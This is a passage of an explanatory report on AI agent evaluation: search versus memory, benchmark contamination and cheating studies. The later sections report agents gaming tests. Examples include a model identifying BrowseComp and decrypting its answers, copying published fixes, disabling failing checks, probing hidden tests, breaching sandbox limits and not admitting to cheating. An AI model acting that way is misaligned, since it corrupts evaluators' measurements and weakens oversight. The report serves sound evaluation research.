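Braintrust's result could mean that search makes up for differences in models' knowledge. Without search, GPT-5.6 Terra answered 64% of questions about events in May 2025 but 34% about events in December 2025. GLM-5.2 had very little knowledge of any of these months. Much of the original 47.9-point gap therefore probably came from differences in how recent the models' training data was, and search gave all four models access to the missing facts.

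Alternatively, the gap may be small because the questions mostly test lookup. With You.com, GPT needed only one or two searches for 74% of the questions and got about 90% of those right. If one good page contains the answer, any model that can read the page will do well. The small gap would then be weak evidence of which model is better at research.

A simple calculation shows how much of what a model was missing it gained from search:

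recovered share = (score with search − score without search) / (100 − score without search)

With You.com, the recovered share is 79% for GLM and DeepSeek, 72% for Claude and 69% for GPT. GPT has the highest score but the lowest recovered share, which suggests that its remaining lead comes partly from memory. GPT isn't necessarily worse at searching, because the questions it can't answer from memory are probably harder than average.

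Mistakes in the answer key can also shrink the gap. GPT failed 132 questions with both search tools, and Braintrust suspects that some of the reference answers are wrong. If so, even a perfect agent would score below 100%, which limits how far strong models can outscore weaker ones.

BrowseComp-Plus shows that models' scores can differ widely even when they use the same search program. With the better search program, scores ranged from 10% for Qwen3-32B to 70% for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 led Qwen3-32B by 25 points when both had to search, but by only 10 points when they received all the supporting documents. Much of the difference came from how the models searched, since Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than one search per question.

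Questions can also be difficult because web search returns contradictory or unhelpful pages, and *SealQA* tests models on such questions. GPT-5 with tools scored at most 43.2% on the benchmark's hardest set. If an evaluator finds a small gap between models on simple news questions, adding questions like these would show whether the models are equally good at research or only at lookup.

### Agents that search to check a guess

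Even on hard research questions, a high score may owe a lot to memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined this with one shared search tool for all models, and reports three results:

- Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.
- In over half of the agents' queries, the key information came from the model's own reasoning and not from earlier search results. When a search did return supporting evidence, agents used it within the next three steps less than a third of the time.
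- When the researchers removed all the supporting documents from BrowseComp-Plus, six models averaged 6.2% with search, compared with 26.1% without any tools.

Fan and colleagues conclude that agents often guess an answer from memory and use search mainly to confirm it. The origin of the queries supports this, although starting from a guess can also be a good way to research a question. The test with missing documents is harder to interpret. Agents abandoned correct guesses when they found no support for them, but doing so is often sensible, and the remaining documents included misleading ones. An agent that used search only to confirm its guess might have kept its original answer.

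To reduce the role of memory, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. Without tools, none of the models they tested got more than 2% right. With search, eleven models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. Human testers solved about 30% of the questions from each benchmark, so the new questions do not seem inherently harder. However, the shared search tool may cover recent, obscure pages poorly, which would also lower the models' scores.

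Some rankings changed between the two benchmarks. DeepSeek v3.2, for example, rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp. But the rank correlation between them was still 0.74, where 1 means an identical order, so The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* exaggerates when it describes the leaderboard rankings as falling apart. BrowseComp and its Chinese version had a correlation of 0.87, but with only eleven models the difference could be due to chance.

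A score with built-in search can include both answers the model found and answers it remembered. Reporting a score without tools alongside it at least shows how much the model could answer from memory. Questions about recent events also help, but evaluators need to replace them regularly because later models will have trained on the facts.

### Private questions and a changing index

Outside evaluators often keep test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Testing a model on its vendor's servers reveals the questions to the vendor even without search. Search can spread them further, because queries may contain large parts of a question and may go to other companies. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, web searches by OpenAI models go to Bing under separate terms, and Microsoft's standard data protection agreement does not cover those searches.

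Using a shared search service doesn't keep the queries private, because the company that runs it receives them instead. Searching a document collection on the evaluator's own machines does keep them private, but the model's vendor still sees the test questions unless the model also runs on those machines.

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train on data from their developer interfaces without the customer's permission. How long they keep the data depends on the model, the tool and the customer's contract:

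- By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), eligible customers can have the company keep neither after it has processed a request.
- Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. It offers some customers a temporary exception for the Fable models.
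- For Anthropic's other models, a zero-retention agreement covers basic web search but not searches in which Claude filters the results with code. Anthropic's *Server tools* explains how to turn the filtering off.

Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool use filtering by default, so evaluators who need zero retention can't test the default configuration. Their results may differ from what most customers would get.

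Safety evaluators may have less privacy than zero-retention agreements suggest. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company may keep conversations for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them, even under such an agreement. Test questions about weapons or cyberattacks seem especially likely to trigger those systems. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. An outside evaluator can't check how a vendor handles the data, so they have to trust the vendor to keep the questions private.

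Evaluators also depend on the vendor when they compare scores over time, because the vendor can change its search index or ranking without renaming the tool. Suppose an agent scores 70% in March and 75% in June with a newer model. The newer model may be better, but the search may also have improved, or the test's answers may have appeared online. Running the March model again in June would help separate these explanations. If it also scores 75%, the newer model probably isn't the reason for the gain.

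## When the agent finds the test's answers on the web

An agent with web search can also raise its score by finding the test itself. Researchers publish benchmarks, people copy and discuss the questions, and search engines index the copies. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent retrieves material derived from the test while taking it, such as questions with their answers. The agent can then copy an answer it should have worked out.

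If a vendor trains a model on pages that contain the test, the model may remember the answers, which can raise its score with or without tools. Search-time contamination affects only runs with web access, so a score without tools doesn't reveal it. It can affect a benchmark that came out after the model's training ended, and it can get worse from month to month as copies of the test spread. Unlike a memorised answer, it usually leaves evidence in the transcript.

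Dammu (2026), in *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, measured the two problems separately on five sets of questions. A large archive of web text stood in for training data. For search-time contamination, Dammu entered each question into a search engine and checked the first three pages of results. The table shows how often a page closely matched both the question and its answer:

| | Training archive | Live search |
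|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| HotpotQA | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| SimpleQA | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| FreshQA | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| WebQuestions | 3.6% | 1.5% |

SQuAD has the lowest rate in the archive and the highest in live search, so a check for one problem is of little use in detecting the other. Dammu considers these rates lower bounds because the method misses paraphrases. However, some matches may be ordinary sources. For SQuAD, 302 of the matching documents came from Wikipedia, and an agent that answers from Wikipedia is doing research. Another 967 came from the website of one of SQuAD's creators, which is a much clearer case of contamination.

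### Three Perplexity agents on three benchmarks

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents from the search company Perplexity in May and June 2025. The benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions, each asked four times). An attempt counted as contaminated if the agent's sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

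| | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.4% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

In some transcripts, the agent replaced its own answer with the published one after comparing the two. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research was 20 points more accurate.

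Those gaps could also arise if the contaminated questions were easier. To rule this out, Han and colleagues reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15 points, a drop that question difficulty can't explain. With only 80 or so affected questions per agent on Humanity's Last Exam, the true effect could be several points larger or smaller.

The rerun also revealed an effect that the simpler comparison missed. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on contaminated questions than on the others, but blocking Hugging Face lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the contaminated ones.

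### What the five search conditions isolate

Han and colleagues then ran the full benchmarks under five conditions:

| Condition | What the agent could search | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Nothing | What the agent can answer without the web |
| Default | The whole web | Compared with no search: everything search adds, including leaked answers |
| Hugging Face blocked | The rest of the web | Compared with the default: what Hugging Face adds |
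| Only Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Compared with no search: what Hugging Face can add without other sources |
| Date cutoff | Pages from before the benchmark's release | Compared with the default: what later pages add |

With search, Sonar Deep Research's score roughly tripled on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of these gains. GPQA scores barely changed under any condition, which suggests the agents could answer most of its questions without the web.

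The date cutoff lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, though they stayed well above the scores without search. Some of the later pages that helped the agents may have been copies or discussions of the benchmarks. But the cutoff also removes legitimate pages, such as new research papers, so we can't attribute the whole drop to contamination. Perplexity's filter relies on the dates stored with pages and can mishandle pages that have none.

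### Why the other vendors' tools may not be clean

Han and colleagues also tried Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents with the vendors' own search tools, and these agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that several of the tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

The tools may still have been contaminated despite this result. The check recognised only Hugging Face addresses that contained a benchmark's name, so it would have missed answers in papers, blogs or copies on other sites. The vendors' interfaces also offered too few search filters to repeat the blocking experiments. Later studies found leaked answers in runs by Gemini and Claude agents.

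Outside evaluators still have trouble checking whether built-in search returned a test's answers, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets them read the text of the results. They can open the same URLs later, but that helps only if the pages haven't changed.

### How much a leak changes the total score

The effect on the total score depends on how many questions leak and how much each leak helps:

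inflation = share of questions affected × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy on the same questions without it)

When 3% of questions are affected and accuracy on them is 15 points higher as a result, the overall score is inflated by 0.03 × 15 = 0.45 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, that is about 11 extra correct answers out of 2,500 questions.

The leak's effect on the score is smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.9 points for an agent that scores 25% on this benchmark. Unlike sampling error, the effect doesn't shrink when the test has more questions. It doesn't change the difference between two agents' scores if both benefit equally, but it does if only one agent's search tool finds the leaked pages.

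A leak that adds 0.45 points to an agent's score can decide a ranking only if the agents are less than half a point apart. Han and colleagues give the example of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, which were 2.2 points apart on Humanity's Last Exam. A 0.45-point leak could not reverse that order, but a leak that added more points could. If an agent would answer only 20% of the leaked questions correctly without copying, copying every answer would add 80 points to its score on those questions and 2.4 points to its total.

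Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, found that inflation varied widely between agents on BrowseComp. They compared each agent's results with and without filters that blocked leaked material:

| | Attempts affected | Accuracy on those, without → with filters | Total score, without → with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
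| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |

The order of these five agents stays the same with filters, but Agents-A1's gap behind Apodex-mini grows from 0.8 to 5.8 points. Agents-A1 also drops below Pang and colleagues' own agent, Glasseeker-9B, which scored 61.6%. The researchers have an interest in that result, but they released the filters, so others can repeat the test.

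### Medical questions and deep research agents

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. Most of their results come from Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose transcripts show every search and page. They distinguish three kinds of leak:

- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include an address associated with a benchmark or an exam website.
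- Question-context leakage: a page contains the question's wording or its source passage, but not the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: a page contains both the question and its correct answer.

A program detected the first two by matching addresses and text, and a language model judged whether a page gave the answer. Human checks of the explicit leaks on two benchmarks found few false alarms, but on one of them the method missed about a sixth of the real cases. The share of questions with an explicit leak varied greatly:

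| | Questions | Explicit answer leaks |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% |

Older exam questions tend to leak more because people have had longer to copy them to study sites and forums.

Explicit leaks clearly helped the agent. On MedQA, its answer was correct 8% of the time just before it found a leak and 90% of the time one step later. The first figure is a little low because Wang and colleagues counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet given an answer. Finding the question without its answer did not reliably help, but on four benchmarks it made an explicit leak 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely at each later step. Evaluators could therefore treat finding the question alone as an early warning.

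Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those whose search results contained no benchmark-related address, a difference of 4 points. But only three questions had their answers explicitly leaked, so copying could have added at most 2 points. The questions with benchmark-related addresses may have been easier, and with so few questions the difference could also be chance.

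MedMCQA gives a better estimate because it had 507 explicit leaks. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the others. If the two groups are equally difficult, the leaks added about 2.5 points to the total score. The effect is modest even though a quarter of the answers leaked, because the agent could already answer most of the questions.

Google's Gemini Deep Research is a starker example. It visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. These leaks could hardly have raised its score, which was 99% with search and 97% without, but the 99% doesn't measure how well it does medical research.

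Another commercial agent, Valyu, had no leaks on MedQA, perhaps because its search draws on selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. Wang and colleagues then tested Valyu on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. They report a leak rate of 78% in the main text but 65 out of 100 in the appendix. Many of these cases may be legitimate research, since a doctor with the same question would also look for the original article. They count as contamination only if the benchmark is meant to test reasoning without that article.

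### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, and its creators encrypted the published answers. In one of Anthropic's setups, a coordinating agent assigned research to other agents that could search the web, open pages and run code. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an improved detection method flagged 11 questions that this setup had solved in an unintended way.

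In two cases, the model worked out which test it was taking. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how the model began to suspect, after hundreds of failed searches, that the question came from a benchmark. It identified BrowseComp, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them using publicly available material. It checked one answer with an ordinary web search and submitted the other directly.

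The model tried the same approach on 16 other questions but ran into technical obstacles. In four cases, it abandoned the question to look for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer. Searching for the test can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

Anthropic doesn't consider this a safety failure, because it had not restricted how the model could search. But the two answers are invalid as a measurement of web research. They are instead evidence that the model can identify a test and get past its protection.

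Anthropic made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Flagged | Still correct after a rerun | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 8 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | Not rerun | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 5 | 82.62% | 82.07% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | Not rerun | 74.72% | 74.01% |

Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran the flagged questions for the multi-agent setups, but marked the flagged answers wrong for the single agents. The choice affects Opus's score, which would have been 85.94% if all 11 of its flagged answers had been marked wrong. Rerunning is fairer because the model could solve most of those questions without the leak.

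The corrections are small, and none changes the order of these four results. But they depend on which cases the detection method catches, and an earlier version of the method missed these cases. Anthropic also lowered Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0% after the improved method found three more cases.

### Traces left by earlier runs

Testing an agent can leak answers to agents tested later. Pang and colleagues show examples in which an agent found the answer to its current question in published logs from earlier evaluations or in another agent's saved transcript. Transcripts can also reveal which searches worked and what reasoning led to the answer. Research papers cause the same problem when they print test questions and answers as examples.

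An agent's search queries could leave traces on the web even if nobody publishes a transcript. Some websites create a public page for each search that visitors make. If an agent enters part of a test question into such a site's search box, the page may preserve the wording, and a search engine may index it. A later agent that searches for the same words could then find the page, which might show that others have searched for the same thing or reveal an earlier agent's guess. None of the studies above measured how often this happens.

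Publishing full transcripts is risky because agents may find test answers in them. Han and colleagues warn that open search logs can spread benchmark data, but they also recommend releasing transcripts so that others can check for contamination, and released their own. Pang and colleagues print several BrowseComp answers in their appendix. Sharing transcripts with other researchers on request would let them check for contamination without putting more answers where search engines can find them.

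### Blocking websites

The simplest remedy is to block websites that host the test, which both OpenAI's and Anthropic's search tools allow. The block has to cover every tool that can reach the web. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked 27 URL patterns in both search and page fetching, including Hugging Face, homework sites, the benchmark's own paper, and individual blog posts and discussion threads.

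A list like this covers only known leaks. Answers can reappear on new sites, and Han and colleagues' results suggest that pages outside Hugging Face may account for much of the contamination. Blocking more sites would also remove legitimate evidence that some of them hold. Dammu found matching pages on Wikipedia, GitHub and sites that host research papers, all of which a good research agent should be able to use.

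Pang and colleagues also filter search queries and results that name a benchmark. This would stop an agent that searches for the test by name, but not one that happens to find a copy under another name. Blocking still seems worthwhile, because it removes the most obvious leaks and lets evaluators measure the leaks' effect by rerunning the affected questions.

### Limiting search by date

Evaluators can also restrict search to pages from before the test's release. Date limits are especially important in forecasting tests, where researchers ask about events whose outcomes they already know and try to show the model only information from before the outcome. These tests usually leak news about the outcome rather than a copy of the test, but the date filters fail in ways that would affect other benchmarks too.

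El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions. They collected roughly 100 pages per question, and a language model judged whether each page contained information from after the cutoff date.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
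| Questions with at least one page giving a strong clue | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

An agent that opens only a few pages per question would find fewer of these leaks. The language model's ratings matched human ratings 76% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets through:

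- The website's owners update an old page, for example a list of missile tests.
- An old article displays links to recent news.
- A page gives the wrong date for its last update.
- A complete timeline omits an event, which implies that it never happened.

They also measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages, the same as without any pages, and 0.11 with pages that gave strong clues or revealed the answer. This shows how much leaks can help, but it overstates their usual effect because the test included only questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model received the leaky pages without any clean ones.

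Even a filter that removed every later page might not be enough, because later events can affect how a search engine ranks old pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows this with a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The results prominently featured articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel–Hamas conflict only in 2023.

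El Lahib and colleagues recommend using copies of web pages saved before the cutoff. They did not test this, but it would prevent later edits from reaching the agent. An evaluation that uses saved pages, or any other fixed collection, can't test the vendor's live search.

### Hiding or replacing the questions

Encryption keeps answers out of ordinary search results and makes it less likely that vendors train on them by accident. The BrowseComp case shows that encryption doesn't stop an agent that can find the key and run code. Keeping the key private would prevent this, but other researchers would then have to ask for access to use the benchmark.

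Access controls fail when someone with access shares the data. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both require permission to access on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found that other users had uploaded unprotected copies. Some had removed the canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps vendors recognise a benchmark and exclude it from training.

Private questions are a stronger defence, because an agent can't find a copy that nobody has published. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, and built-in search exposes the questions to the vendor and possibly to other companies. A private test set therefore protects against search-time contamination only while everyone who handles the questions keeps them private.

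New questions leave less time for copies to spread. For *LiveBrowseComp*, question writers had to ensure that the answer could not be found in the first three pages of search results for the question's own text. Reviewers checked that every question depended on recent information, and dropped any that one of three testers solved within 30 minutes.

Such questions don't stay fresh for long. The benchmark appeared on Hugging Face in May 2026, and Pang and colleagues were still using it in October, with filters to block leaked copies. By then its facts were well over 90 days old. Writing and checking replacements by hand every few months would be expensive.

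Dammu proposes having a program generate new questions from a database of facts for each round of testing and record the facts that support each answer. This is cheaper than writing questions by hand, and the questions don't exist online beforehand. But the database limits what the questions can cover, so they may be a poor substitute for open-ended research on the web.

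## When agents with file and shell access take shortcuts

An agent can also find a test's answers without a web search tool. Coding and cybersecurity tests usually give the agent a command line, which can read files, run programs and often reach the internet. Evaluators run these tests in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. If anything the agent can reach reveals the answer or affects the grading, the agent can pass without the skill being tested.

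In a typical coding task, the evaluator picks a real bug that programmers have already fixed and gives the agent the code from before the fix. When the agent finishes, a grader runs hidden tests on the changed code. This setup leaves room for shortcuts because the published fix still exists somewhere, the tests check only part of what a good fix should do, and the agent may be able to change the environment where the tests run.

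### Three kinds of shortcut

An agent can sometimes find a task's solution in its environment. A code repository stores its history, so a careless copy can include the later version that contains the fix. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, found that agents had discovered the answer to a hacking challenge in a configuration file. Internet access can expose far more solutions. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

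Removing one shortcut may leave others available. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) describe removing the fix from a task's repository history. A readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After a suspicious jump in its own model's score, the AI developer Poolside similarly reported in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the repository history was only the shallowest of several layers of shortcuts.

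An agent can also alter the grading or probe it for information. SWE-Bench Pro's original grader ran in the sandbox the agent had used, so changes outside the submitted code could affect the result. When some agents could not download a software library, they made a fake version of it. Their solutions passed in the agent's sandbox but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the same code changes in a clean one. When Dan and colleagues compared three harnesses, they graded attempts only in the agent's sandbox, so their results may include a few undeserved passes.

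In other cases, the harness gives the model the answer. The TAU-bench harness that Kapoor and colleagues discarded, for example, contained leaked test data. A task's instructions can also reveal too much. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 22 SWE-Bench Pro tasks because the instructions gave away details of the solution or the tests. The model only has to read its prompt, so a reviewer looking for suspicious actions can easily miss the problem.

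### CAISI's review of past transcripts

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI searched transcripts of its earlier tests for cheating. They define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The model need not know that it is doing anything wrong. CAISI's *Background* explains that validity depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent.

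The definition covers solution contamination, in which the model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, and grader gaming, in which the model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used three language models as reviewers (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Each reviewer received a transcript, its score, the intended solution and examples of what to flag. The reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and an average of at least 5 counted as a detection. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

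| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of transcripts with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or wrote code to fit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Crashed a server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

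Cybench consists of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the agent must find a hidden string called a flag. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 used an online solution to complete a challenge, one in which o3 did, and none for any other model. The number of attempts varied between models, so these counts don't show which model cheats most often.

On the 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 used later code in two cases, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that would not work as real fixes. In one of the five, it disabled the failing check instead of correcting the cause. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests poor task design was largely responsible.

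Failed shortcuts were much more common than successful ones. Every model in CAISI's analysis of flag guessing guessed at a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the grader restores the tests before running them.

CAISI's percentages are lower bounds from models that are now more than a year old. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found far more cheating when the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and excluding them lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with CAISI's 0.3%, but CAISI's figure is a share of all transcripts, not just passes. As a share of all transcripts, Dreadnode's figure is about 15% (41.5 −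 26.1).

That is still about 50 times CAISI's rate. Newer models may cheat more, but the studies also differed in their prompts, internet access and detection methods. Kouremetis cites another study, Meerkat, that found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. None of these figures is a general rate for AI agents.

### Attempts to cheat in the UK institute's tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. The analysis defines cheating as an agent's attempt to reach the goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly forbid. AISI's rates include failed attempts, unlike CAISI's percentages.

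Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

| | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs are independent, each rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 to 3 points. Chance could therefore explain the order of the three GPT models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

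AISI calls the rates lower bounds because its automated monitor, a language model, may have missed some attempts. The researchers adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples to estimate how many cases it missed. Any remaining false alarms would inflate the rates.

Many attempts fail, so a 14.1% rate of attempts does not mean that GPT-5.4's score was 14.1 points too high. AISI's staff also read the transcripts of its published capability tests to keep successful cheating out of the results. AISI knows of no successful cheating in those results, but it can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed.

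The models' shortcuts included searching the internet for solutions, probing the evaluation software for answers, and attacking systems other than the intended target. They sometimes tried several in one run. In one case, a model facing an accidentally impossible task tried to reach AISI's infrastructure from an outside service. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the GPT models mostly searched the web or attacked other systems, while the Claude models tended to bypass the limits of the sandbox.

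AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats. It concludes that how a vendor trains a model has a substantial effect on cheating. That is plausible, but five models from two vendors are too few to rule out a moderate trend with capability.

Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable way to detect cheating, because they did not consistently admit to it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

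The reasoning that models write while they work was also not enough to detect cheating reliably. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. Evaluators therefore need a record of what the agent did, which vendor-run tools don't always provide in full.

### How cheating affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

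Cheating can make a capability estimate almost useless. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

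The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it hasn't shown, while counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Excluding the attempts avoids both problems but leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

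The 270-hour figure is also far longer than the tasks in the test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. An estimate from a curve fitted to such tasks can rise sharply when a few more of the longest ones count as successes.

METR believes that the harness's prompts and the tasks' wording can affect how often a model cheats. The same model might therefore cheat more or less in another harness. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions in response, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

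### How much shortcuts change coding scores

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain compared scores from an ordinary setup with scores from a stricter one that removed each repository's history and blocked the internet except for approved sources of software packages. Jain did the comparison at Cursor, which sells a coding agent and develops its own model, Composer.

| SWE-Bench Pro | Ordinary setup | Strict setup | Drop |
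|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

The drop was under 1 point for the older Claude Opus 4.6, so earlier disagreements over Opus 4.5's score on this benchmark probably have other causes.

Jain also had an AI auditor check 731 Opus 4.8 Max transcripts, and it flagged 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix. That is about 55% of all tasks, yet closing the leaks lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve around three-quarters of those tasks without the fix. Dan and colleagues' figures suggest a similar share, about two-thirds (237 of 351). Both estimates are rough because results vary between runs and blocking the internet can also prevent legitimate work.

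An agent that copies a fix could often have solved the task without it, so rerunning the affected tasks is fairer than marking them wrong.

Luo and colleagues at Scale examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the agent did not complete the intended task. They count an unearned pass as a violation only if the transcript shows how the agent cheated, that it did so deliberately, and that the cheating was relevant to the grade. In one unearned pass, an agent wrote working tests but put them in the wrong file. That pass shows a weakness in the grading and is not evidence of cheating.

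This table shows the share of passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks with at least one violation:

| | Tasks | With a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The sharp falls for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra could mean that vendors have trained newer models to cheat less. They could also mean that the newer models had fewer opportunities to cheat, since Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the internet and repository history.

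The rate also includes only tasks that a model passed, so a task drops out if the model stops cheating and fails it as a result. This explains only a small part of Fable 5.1's improvement, because Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the same 36 tasks.

The violation rate also depends on the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 13% of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 68% in SWE-Bench Pro. AISI found no clear trend, while Luo and colleagues found a rise before the latest models. Both findings can be correct, since the tests offered different shortcuts and AISI also counted failed attempts.

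### Cheating or resourcefulness

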